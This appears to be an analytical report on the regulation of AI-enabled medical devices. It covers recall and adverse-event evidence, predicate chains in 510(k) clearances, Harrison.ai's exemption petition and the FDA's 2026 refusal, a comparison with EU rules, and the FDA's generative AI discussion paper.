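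Windecker and colleagues found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in their study (4.8%) by the end of August 2024. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events across 60 of them. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault could count several times.

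Two studies provide a benchmark for 510(k) devices in general. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covered 16 years of clearances. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) compared plastic surgery devices with all other 510(k) devices.

| Source | Devices | Share recalled |
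|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 AI devices, authorised up to August 2024 | 4.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 AI devices, recalls up to November 2024 | 6.3% |
| Everhart and colleagues | 35,176 devices cleared 2003–2018, Class I and II recalls up to 2020 | 11.4% |
| Dhawan and colleagues | 45,182 devices cleared 2008–2023, excluding plastic surgery | 11.4% |

The AI devices look safer in this table partly because they are newer. Many had been on sale for only a year or two when the researchers stopped counting. Lee and colleagues corrected for this by estimating recall rates over fixed periods. They estimated that makers recall 3.4% of AI devices within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The five-year figure is still below 11.4%, but the gap is smaller.

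The most quoted figure from the same study is that 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. This figure measures the timing of recalls, but a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), wrongly presented it as showing that makers recall AI devices twice as often. The newness of the devices inflates this figure too, since a device cleared 18 months ago can only have had early recalls. Some of the difference may be real, but the raw comparison can't show how much.

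Many entries on the FDA's list are machines that contain AI, such as scanners and laboratory analysers. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the same 903 devices and separated those that combine software with hardware from those that are software alone. Makers had recalled 29 of the 239 combined products (12.1%) and 14 of the 664 software-only products (2.1%). Most of the triage and detection programs in the disputed chains are software alone, so their recall rate is lower than the headline figure suggests.

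The distinction also affects what these studies can show about testing. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year and specialty, but not for hardware. Ren and colleagues, who did adjust for hardware, found a much weaker link. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Their statistical method pulls small effects towards zero, which may account for some of the difference. Missing studies may still make recalls more likely, but Lee and colleagues' estimate probably overstated the effect.

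### Why a recall rate is not a harm rate

A recall rate is the proportion of products recalled, so it does not measure the proportion of patients harmed. A triage program used in several hundred hospitals could miss 12% of brain bleeds when it should miss 6%, and its maker would never recall it if nobody noticed. Another maker might recall a program because its manual lacks a warning, even if the program has hurt no one.

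Recalls also depend on how dangerous a type of device is and how closely people watch it. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared devices that had gone through premarket approval with devices cleared by 510(k). The approved devices had 2.7 times the risk of any recall and 7.3 times the risk of a high-risk recall. The difference comes from the devices rather than the approval process, because the FDA requires premarket approval for products like pacemakers, which can kill when they fail and whose faults are therefore hard to overlook.

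Some corrections never enter the recall database. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that the makers had not labelled as recalls. Such updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had gone through version updates. An update might fix a dangerous fault or make a minor interface change, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

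### Reports of malfunctions and injuries

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths, to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 63% of them, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter for home use. (The text of the paper attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but the paper's own table has the four busiest product codes at 82%.)

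The main product code for radiology triage software, QAS, had two reports in the whole period, one malfunction and one injury, while the glucose meter had 275. These counts are little evidence of which product is safer, since no one knows how often people used each. But a person who doubts a glucose reading can prick a finger again, whereas a missing alert gives a radiologist no sign that the software has made an error.

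The reports also lack detail. None of the 943 recorded where the event took place, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two described deaths, and in both the reporter said either that the device was not involved or that nothing indicated it was. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a protocol for a review of such reports, lists reasons staff don't file them: they don't connect the event with the device, they don't know how to report it, or their workplace has no habit of reporting.

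Reports and recalls don't match up well either. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers publish in 18 European countries, and found no entries for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Mismatched names may explain some of these gaps, but the results suggest that reports miss problems serious enough for a maker to act on.

The TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, has prompted direct allegations that an added AI function hurt people. In 2021, when the system had been on sale for about three years, its distributor, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before the change and at least 100 afterwards. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who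 suffered strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

The later period is longer, but reports per year still rose about ninefold. Greater use or greater willingness to report could explain the rise only if it had grown by a similar factor, and the reports do not include the number of operations. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. The AI features that Acclarent advertised identify parts of the anatomy and plot a path between two points, so an ordinary tracking fault, rather than the AI, might be responsible. The lawsuits may produce evidence that the FDA's database lacks.

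### Predicates and later recalls

None of this links harm to the way devices build on one another. Two studies in the January 2023 issue of *JAMA* looked for such a link among 510(k) devices of all kinds.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, 56 of which (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. They also found 265 newer devices that had cited one of the 156 as a predicate. Compared with matched controls, devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

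This is strong evidence that related devices tend to have similar problems, but it is not evidence for predicate creep. In one respect it suggests the opposite, because a new device that closely copies a flawed one is likely to inherit the flaw, and a maker that moved further from a bad predicate might do better. Some types of device are also riskier than others, and a device usually belongs to the same type as its predicate.

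Everhart and colleagues used a computer program to extract the predicates from the public files of their 35,176 devices, then tested which features of a submission were associated with a later recall. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a 9.3 percentage point higher probability of recall. Citing more predicates was also associated with a higher probability, by 1.25 percentage points for each standard deviation. This fits Lefkovich and Rothenberg's finding about devices with several predicates, although a complicated product may both need more predicates and fail more often. Devices that relied on older predicates had slightly fewer recalls. This is mildly unfavourable to AI software, whose typical predicate is about two years old.

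Everhart and colleagues also tested how much each device differed from its predicates, which comes closest to measuring creep. They found no discernible association between technological difference and recalls, as McCarty (2023) reported in *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalks*. The large sample gives this finding some weight. But the clearances they studied ended in 2018, before most AI devices existed, and the FDA may have asked for more testing when a device differed a lot, which would hide any added risk. They also compared each device only with its immediate predicates, so a long series of small differences would have looked harmless in their data.

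The FDA responded to the two papers by comparing fewer than 150 recalls in five years with more than 120,000 devices, as quoted in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*. It presumably meant only the most serious recalls, since 11.4% of 510(k) devices have had some kind of recall. The comparison gives a sense of the absolute risk, but it doesn't explain why some families of devices do so much worse than others.

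The best evidence on the effect of many small changes to one product comes from high-risk devices outside AI. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) followed 373 devices with premarket approval and almost 10,800 later modifications, which the FDA had approved as supplements to the original applications. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The type of supplement that typically expands a device's indications, the only type that requires clinical data, had no separate association with recall after the researchers adjusted for the total number of supplements. Dubin and colleagues suggest that the clinical data may have offered some protection, but there were only 132 supplements of this type, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

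The study cannot show that the changes caused the faults, because two-thirds of the supplements were notices of manufacturing changes, and widely used devices tend to collect both more supplements and more recalls. Individual cases are more persuasive. The Sprint Fidelis and Riata defibrillator leads each reached the market as a modification of a device approved in the mid-1990s, and each original device had 80 or more supplements by 2012. Their makers recalled the leads in 2007 and 2011, after multiple deaths and after surgeons had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients. Lefkovich and Rothenberg add surgical mesh to the failures outside AI that researchers attribute partly to predicate creep.

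No study of AI devices appears to have linked distance from the predicate to later harm. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues included information about predicates in their models. Li and colleagues came closest with an exploratory comparison of first reports to the FDA, but it was too imprecise to settle the question.

### Use beyond the label

In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about triage software for blocked brain arteries, a type of software that began with ContaCT. According to the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know the software was only for triage. The agency warned that relying on it for diagnosis could lead to injury or death.

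The letter describes two mistakes. A doctor may take the absence of an alert to mean that no artery is blocked, which the software cannot establish, or may trust the software on arteries that its maker did not design or test it to check. Both mistakes are easy to make with a program that sends alerts straight to a stroke specialist. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* quotes the physician Vivek Bansal, who thought any over-reliance would come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient in very little time.

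The letter shows that the FDA was aware of the problem, but it gives no figures on how common it was. Ren and colleagues provide some indirect support. Of their 903 devices, 31 had a report or notice about usage, a category that covers people using a product in ways its maker did not expect, and makers recalled 12 of those 31. But the category also includes every other sort of user error, and they did not check whether each report came before the recall. A European safety notice is a maker's own announcement of a correction, so the notice and the recall may describe the same event.

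Experiments show that doctors can follow bad advice from software. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations of its advice did not significantly reduce the loss. The same review cites evidence that people accept fewer alerts as the number grows. If radiologists behave the same way, each finding that a company adds could weaken the response to the alerts a hospital already has. These experiments do not show how often that happens on a working ward.

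A good study would follow a group of hospitals as they switched on a wider set of alerts, with start dates assigned in random order so that hospitals still waiting could serve as the comparison. The researchers would log every scan, including those that set off no alert, and note patients outside the cleared group, such as children. They would record who opened each alert first, whether anyone acted on it before a radiologist had read the scan, and whether scans without alerts began to wait longer or be read more quickly. Independent experts would reread a random sample of the scans without alerts and check them against later records to find what everyone had missed. The researchers would also compare deaths and disability after 90 days.

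In 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model, reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A later randomised trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. The software's errors looked more alarming than the patients' results, which would not have revealed those errors on their own.

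### Two readings of a low count

Makers have recalled only about one in fifty software-only AI products, which may be reassuring. Companies test the software on a separate set of scans for each new finding before clearance, and a radiologist still reads every image that triage software sorts, so many of the software's errors never affect a patient. The one large study that measured how much devices differ technologically from their predicates found no link between that difference and recalls. If incremental clearances regularly produced dangerous products, one might expect some sign of it by now.

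On the other reading, the failures occur but are hard to see. The correct diagnosis is seldom known when the software makes an error, and may emerge weeks later in another department, if at all. The FDA doubts that users can readily spot such errors. The two reports on triage software in MAUDE fit this reading well. A few hundred hospitals using alerts that each miss several per cent of cases must have produced thousands of misses, and almost none were reported. We therefore cannot tell from the reports whether radiologists caught nearly all the misses or hardly any.

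Both readings of the recall record are probably right in part. Sudden, visible failures, such as software that crashes or attaches results to the wrong patient, seem uncommon, because people notice them and makers have to respond. The recall data are nearly uninformative about slow or subtle losses of performance, which are the kind one would expect from a long series of small changes.

There are also too few recalls to detect anything but a large effect. A standard formula gives the number of recalls a study needs for an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% level:

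recalls needed ≈ 7.85 / (p × (1 − p) × (ln HR)²)

Here p is the share of devices that changed in the way under study, and HR is the ratio of their recall rate to that of the other devices. With the 16% share that Li and colleagues found for changes of body part and the 43 recalls in the 903-device study, researchers could reliably detect only a ratio of about 3.2 or higher, which means devices with a new body part being recalled more than three times as often as the rest. Detecting the ratio of 1.43 that Li and colleagues estimated for first reports would take about 450 recalls, far more than AI devices have had.

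In August 2026 ECRI, a patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Staff can now report a faulty alert, but only if someone notices the fault. More reports would help only a little without a count of how often people use each device.

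## The dispute of 2025 and 2026 over how much review each step needs

Recalls and injury reports cannot show whether each new function of an AI device needs its own review, so people have argued about it in letters to the FDA. In October 2025 a manufacturer asked the agency to let experienced companies skip the 510(k) for many radiology products. The FDA refused in April 2026, and in August it asked the public how to handle generative AI. Most of those who wrote in stood to gain or lose by the outcome, but their letters and the FDA's reply contain some facts about clearance that the public summaries leave out.

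### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software reads chest X-rays and brain CT scans, filed the petition through a consultancy, Rubrum Advising. The petition covered the four disputed types of software: triage, detection, diagnosis, and detection combined with diagnosis. Under its proposed terms, a maker with one clearance for triage software could sell more triage software without a new 510(k) (Federal Register, 2025). A maker with one clearance for any of the other three types could sell new products of all three, also without a new 510(k).

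In return, a maker that used the exemption would have to monitor its products after sale, put the instructions inside the software, and sell only to sites that trained their staff to use it. It would still have to meet the special controls for each device type and be subject to FDA inspection. Makers could still file an ordinary 510(k) instead. Harrison.ai estimated in its press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, that the affected product codes accounted for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

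Under this exemption, Aidoc's 2018 clearance for brain bleeds would have qualified it to launch every later triage alert, including the eleven findings of January 2026, without first sending the FDA any test results. The usual limits on exemptions would still have required a maker to file if its product had a new intended use or worked by a fundamentally different technology, but the maker would have made that judgement itself. Since the FDA already accepts that alerts for brain bleeds and for free gas in the abdomen share an intended use, few new findings would have required a filing.

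The case for the petition begins with delays for patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its later reply to the FDA, Harrison.ai cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033 and estimates that AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. The company contends that radiologists in Europe, the UK and the Asia-Pacific region routinely use tools that their American colleagues lack, because US rules push makers to narrow their products. A product cleared for the US market may look for only one or two conditions, while a radiologist looks at everything on an image. *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, in Radiology Business, quotes the petition's description of the American pathway as "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI".

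Much of the burden comes from reader studies, in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. The regulations for detection and diagnosis software require evidence that readers improve but do not prescribe this kind of study. The American College of Radiology told its members that, according to the petition, the FDA commonly recommends it anyway. A reader study needs enough positive cases of each finding, so its cost rises with each finding on the label. An exempt maker could choose a cheaper test, such as one study covering many findings at once.

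Harrison.ai also argued that the FDA already had the power to do this. The agency had granted partial exemptions in 2018, the first Trump administration had proposed something similar for radiology AI, and the law lets the FDA use postmarket surveillance as a special control, as Carey reported in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

The FDA has a limited number of reviewers, and it is sensible to assign them where they find the most problems. Lunit, a Korean maker of radiology AI, wrote in support that for experienced makers a new 510(k) for each small update or new type of lesion brings "diminishing returns for safety". That would be a strong argument if an established company's fifth submission nearly always went through without trouble. The FDA held the records that would show whether it did.

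Congress set deadlines for petitions of this kind. Once the FDA publishes one, it must take comments for 60 days and decide within 120. If it does not respond within 180 days of receiving the petition, the petition counts as granted. Harrison.ai filed on 21 or 22 October, so all four types of software would have been exempt if the FDA had not responded by about 20 April.

The FDA generally weighs four factors when it considers exempting a Class II device:

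- The device has no significant history of false claims or of risks that come from its inherent characteristics.
- The characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established.
- Users would readily detect changes that affect safety before those changes cause harm, or the changes would not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
- Changes would be unlikely to move the device into a different class.

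### What radiologists and researchers replied

The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, passed on its members' concerns and listed ten conditions in case the FDA granted the petition in some form. It did not ask the agency to refuse the petition.

The College warned that the proposal could encourage "strategic" submissions, in which a company seeks one easy clearance only to qualify harder products for the exemption. Lefkovich and Rothenberg had described this intermediate-device tactic, but the proposal would have made it more rewarding because the FDA would not have reviewed the next product at all.

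To prevent this, the College proposed that an earlier clearance should count only if it was for the same type of device, a comparable technology and a related clinical field. Software that finds abnormalities on flat chest X-rays would not qualify a maker to sell software for three-dimensional chest CT, but experience with chest CT would qualify it for CT of the abdomen and pelvis. A clearance for a narrow neural network would not cover a product using a general-purpose foundation model, unless the new product did a similarly narrow task. So the College was more concerned about changes in the kind of image or model than about a move from one organ to another.

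The College also noticed that the exemption would end the public record, because makers would no longer file 510(k) summaries for exempt devices. Every count of changed organs and tasks depends on those summaries. The College therefore wanted makers to post a model card, a short standard description of the software and its performance, where hospitals could read it before buying.

The College wrote in its letter that hospitals get no dedicated payment for checking that AI tools work on their own patients. A large academic centre might manage the work without it, but a small practice would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. The College wanted every exempt device to report to an independent national registry. It considered the FDA's existing malfunction database unsuitable because a radiologist who disagrees with the software writes a report and rarely files a complaint.

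The College came close to the petitioner's position on one point. It suggested that, for devices restricted to people qualified to read the images unaided, the FDA could rely on tests of the software alone and drop the requirement to show that the software improves readers' performance. Harrison.ai later asked for the same thing.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition outright. It argued that radiology AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or leaving a scan waiting too long, whereas a conventional device more often breaks in a way people notice. It also objected that a model for mammograms gives no assurance about one for lung nodules, because the patients, the physics of the images and the artefacts all differ. This is true but does not fully answer the argument, because Harrison.ai had not proposed that one model's accuracy carries over to another.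 It assumed that a company that has learned to build and test one such product can be trusted to build and test the next.

RSNA's other concern was that practices run software from several vendors at once. Each vendor updates on its own schedule, and none can see how the tools affect one another. RSNA wanted hospitals as well as makers to report problems to the FDA. It wanted makers to publish version histories and keep old versions available, so that practices could find out what an update had changed. It also proposed requiring predetermined change control plans, which are now voluntary.

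The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, went through the FDA's criteria one by one in *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026). It argued that a clean history proves little when reporting is voluntary and good follow-up studies are rare. It also argued that routine testing might eventually reveal a fault, but too many patients could be harmed first.

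The Center's most telling evidence is about older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. After American clinics adopted it widely, studies found that it raised recalls and false positives without clearly reducing deaths from breast cancer, and a large 2015 analysis found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or the overall number of cancers detected. The Center offered this as a reason to keep review before sale. But the early products had already passed FDA review, and follow-up in ordinary clinics exposed the problem. The example supports better monitoring at least as strongly as it supports keeping the 510(k).

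Makers disagreed about the petition. Quibim supported it if the FDA added safeguards, and complained that companies had to pursue narrow clearances for single findings. RevealDx, which had received a clearance that same month and would probably have qualified for the exemption, urged the FDA to reject the petition entirely. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, also strongly opposed it.

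A simple count of the comments can mislead. AuntMinnie reported that most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition, while Innolitics (2026) sorted 20 of them and found six in favour, eight in favour with conditions and six against. The difference depends partly on how one classifies commenters who would accept the idea with heavy changes. Innolitics also counted the College of Radiology as an opponent, which the College's letter does not support.

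### The FDA's refusal

The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter. The agency argued that the exemption would not serve the public interest and that the law did not allow it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

The FDA first argued that little can be inferred from one clearance about a maker's next device. When it finds a device substantially equivalent, its conclusion covers only that device and its predicate, not the company's methods. A maker might hold a clearance without being proficient in the development process that produced the device, and even a proficient maker might work differently next time. The FDA thought the petition offered no evidence to the contrary.

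The agency then produced its own figures on all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. Reviewers had put every one on hold before clearing it, each time for reasons that included poor test methods or poor results. Many of the makers already had an authorisation for such software.

This figure is the most informative fact to come out of the dispute, because outsiders see only the finished clearance. It contradicts the idea that experienced makers' submissions need little checking. However, a hold only pauses the review while reviewers ask for more information, and all of these devices eventually reached the market. The figure also covers a single product code, so it cannot show whether reviewers find as many problems in triage software.

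Harrison.ai drew the opposite lesson, replying that if every submission falls short, the expectations may be the problem. (Its reply says that the holds concerned testing "in most cases", which is weaker than what AuntMinnie reported from the FDA's letter.) Knowing what happened after each hold would show which reading is right. If makers usually ran better tests and found real weaknesses, the review was useful. If they mostly supplied paperwork or cut findings that worked well, it was expensive and did little good. Harrison.ai sensibly asked the FDA to start tracking how often a maker drops findings or narrows its claims under review. The agency tracks withdrawn and rejected applications, but does not systematically track these changes.

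The FDA also argued that each new indication needs its own understanding of the clinical workflow, its own representative set of images and its own way of establishing the right answer. It said that detection and diagnosis need different tests, because detection software has to find the suspicious spot, while diagnosis software scores a spot that the user has already picked out. The petition would have let a clearance for either one open the way to both.

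Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes in a device by looking at the images. The FDA answered that a patient's true condition may not become known until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The exemption criterion also concerns changes in the device, and a radiologist who sees a few true cases a month would probably not notice a small loss of accuracy.

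The petition would have let each maker judge the risk of its own product and write a monitoring plan to match, and it gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans. The agency instead pointed makers to predetermined change control plans and early meetings with reviewers.

The refusal helps explain what the FDA thinks a 510(k) is for. The agency would not trust a maker to move from one finding to another, yet it has accepted a fracture detector as the predicate for software that looks for breast cancer. The two decisions are consistent if patients are protected by the reviewer who reads the test data for each new indication, and not by the comparison with the predicate. On that view, the chain of predicates gives patients no protection at any step the 510(k) does not examine, such as running fifteen alerts on one screen.

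### How wide the gap with Europe is

AI devices are labelled for fewer findings in the US than in some other markets. By its own count, Harrison.ai had nine FDA clearances covering 13 indications in 2026, while it advertises a chest X-ray system that evaluates more than 100 findings at once. According to Innolitics, other makers told the FDA that their American products were materially narrower than their European ones. The petition reproduced a chart that the radiologist Keith Dreyer had shown to an FDA advisory committee in 2024, which compares the findings AI could report in the US with those available in the UK, the EU and Asia.

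European law makes it easier to list many findings on one label. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, the maker states the product's intended purpose, evaluates the clinical evidence, and shows that the product is safe and performs as described, rather than showing that it resembles a predicate. The maker may use clinical data from an equivalent device under strict conditions. Most diagnostic software then goes to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. A maker can therefore describe a chest X-ray product as helping clinicians with a hundred findings and support them all in one clinical evaluation.

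For most software of this kind, the notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines only a sample of its technical files. This is closer to what Harrison.ai asked for than to the 510(k), because it relies partly on the company once an outside body has approved its processes. But the notified body checks those processes before the first sale and audits them every year, whereas the FDA said in its letter that a 510(k) does not certify a company's methods.

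A maker in the EU must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. The EU's most detailed guidance on significant changes covers products still certified under the older rules. Under it, a wider intended purpose is a significant change, and so, generally, is a new medical function in software. Bug fixes and security patches are not. Adding a disease to a list of named findings would normally widen the purpose, but a maker that worded the purpose broadly from the start has more room to add diseases without widening it.

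| | US 510(k) | Harrison.ai's proposal | EU Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show | The device is as safe and effective as its predicate | The device meets the special controls for its type | The device is safe and performs as claimed |
| Who checks before sale | The FDA, for each device | Nobody outside the company, after the first clearance | A notified body, often from a sample of files |
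| Adding a finding | Usually a new 510(k) | The maker decides, then monitors | The notified body, if the change is substantial |
| Public account of the evidence | A summary for most devices | Instructions for customers | No required summary for most diagnostic software |

Great Britain still uses 2002 regulations based on the EU's earlier directives, and also accepts products with the European CE mark. Under the 2002 rules, some diagnostic software falls into the lowest risk class, and its maker can declare compliance without outside assessment. Part of the gap therefore reflects lighter review in Britain, not only a better fit between European rules and modern software.

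Scope creep in the EU is hard to compare with scope creep in the US because the EU requires public summaries of safety and performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices (bottom row of the table). A European product might have grown from five findings to a hundred without anyone outside the company and its notified body being able to follow the steps.

It is harder to say how much of the gap is the FDA's doing. The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) pathway in 2025, AuntMinnie reported, and in January 2026 it cleared a bundle of eleven findings for Aidoc. While Harrison.ai's petition was pending, the FDA also cleared a triage submission from the company in 95 days, well below the 2024 median of 151. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that it received the submission on 28 November 2025 and cleared it on 3 March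 2026. For triage, at least, the delay seems to come less from FDA review than from the studies a company must run before it files. A narrower American label may also reflect what hospitals can get paid for.

A bigger weakness in the petition's case is that the number of findings a product can detect doesn't measure its benefit to patients. Harrison.ai reports that half of Australian radiologists and more than 40 NHS trusts have its software. That shows demand, but not that patients there fare better than patients whose radiologists use narrower tools, or that the software detects the hundredth finding on its list as well as the first. The company wants the FDA to accept data from other countries, which would also serve the FDA's interest, because hospitals that already run the broad product could supply the comparison nobody has made.

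In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a simpler device regulation that would end the fixed five-year limit on certificates and let makers agree on some future changes with their notified body in advance, much like an American change control plan. It would also move medical devices into the part of the EU's AI Act where the duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing those duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. That same winter, the FDA was deciding whether to lighten its own review.

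### Two axes of risk

The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. MedTech Dive noted that most AI devices the agency has authorised so far do not use generative AI, so the FDA had a chance to settle its approach before the chains of clearances grew long.

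The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis shows how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information without pointing to any action, such as a heart disease risk score. At higher levels, it directs the user to do something, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts without supervision. The other axis shows how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe.

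Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, and advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high, although both only give information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Adding a line that tells the patient to talk to a doctor does not make an answer less directive.

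The grid makes explicit a distinction that Shrestha thought the FDA was already drawing, in which a new kind of claim matters more than a new organ. Moving from one organ to another leaves a product in the same place on the first axis, but a series of updates that turned a risk score into advice and then into orders would appear as movement across the grid. The FDA also recognises that scope can creep within a single conversation. A chat may begin with general information and drift into telling the patient what to do, so the agency would judge a chatbot on realistic conversations of several turns.

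It is less clear how the FDA would use the grid. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the FDA has not matched the regions of the grid to its three device classes or to amounts of evidence, or said which generative products count as devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed the axes as a guide to managing risk but argued that they should not determine a device's class, predicate or route to market. It feared that companies would design products around sharp boundaries.

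The worry about incentives is fair, but the Chamber's version would remove most of the grid's value against creep. If a product's position never affects its route, a maker could move it up the axis one 510(k) at a time, with a little more evidence at each step, and the FDA would never have to ask whether the product was still the same kind of device.

### Testing software like a doctor

Conventional software has limited inputs and fixed outputs, so a maker can test a representative sample of both. In a passage that RAPS quoted, the FDA wrote that the range is too large for this to be practical with generative software. The agency therefore considered assessing AI devices like doctors, whom nobody tests on every patient they might meet. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported the story. The FDA cites, among other sources, a licensure framework that Bergman,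 Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA*.

The maker would first run benchmark tests on the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not only on the underlying model. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them according to risk. Three concern safety: whether the software recognises an emergency, stays within its purpose when a user tries to push it further, and indicates when it is uncertain. Four cover clinical skill, including knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and communicating clearly. Two cover consistency, one across repeated runs and rewordings and the other across groups of patients. The last applies to software that acts as an agent, and covers planning, noticing when a tool has returned an error, and stopping for a human before an irreversible step.

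Clinical confirmation would follow, in one of five forms of increasing rigour:

- The maker runs the software on past patients' real data.
- The software runs in a clinic, but staff do not see its output.
- Actors trained to play patients talk to it.
- Clinicians judge its work on real cases.
- The maker runs a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single right answer, the standard might be the consensus of a clinician panel or the performance of a median clinician.

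Such tests could catch problems that a 510(k) tends to miss. Aidoc's eleven findings were tested separately, whereas an exam of the whole product would have to consider how it behaves when several things are wrong at once. But an exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because people who answer the hard questions can generally handle the easy ones, and that may not be true of software. Passing a broad exam could also become a licence for broad use, so that a device's scope would expand in one jump instead of many steps. The Chamber, a business lobby, also objected to broad claims of "competency" and wanted tests tied to the specific tasks a device will perform, a narrower and arguably safer approach than the regulator had suggested.

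Lenz (2026), a device specialist at a law firm that works for manufacturers, found the testing ideas mostly familiar under new names in *Regulating a Moving Target*, but saw a gap earlier in the process. According to Lenz, a test needs a pass mark based on what the maker set out to build, but the FDA does not explain how to write such requirements for software whose answers vary and which may change continuously.

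### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitor their products more closely afterwards, and this idea divides people most. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for gradual drift.

Four months earlier, the FDA had refused to let Harrison.ai's monitoring replace a 510(k). The two positions are compatible because the FDA would still review every device under the August proposal and could make monitoring a condition. Under the petition, it would have seen nothing before sale and could not have evaluated the monitoring plans.

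Innolitics, which proposed this trade to an FDA committee in 2024, makes the best case for it. A study before sale tests one version of the software on one set of patients, months before launch, and a small company has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is on the market and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells such services and expects its clients to save money, but its argument holds up, and the history of mammography software supports it.

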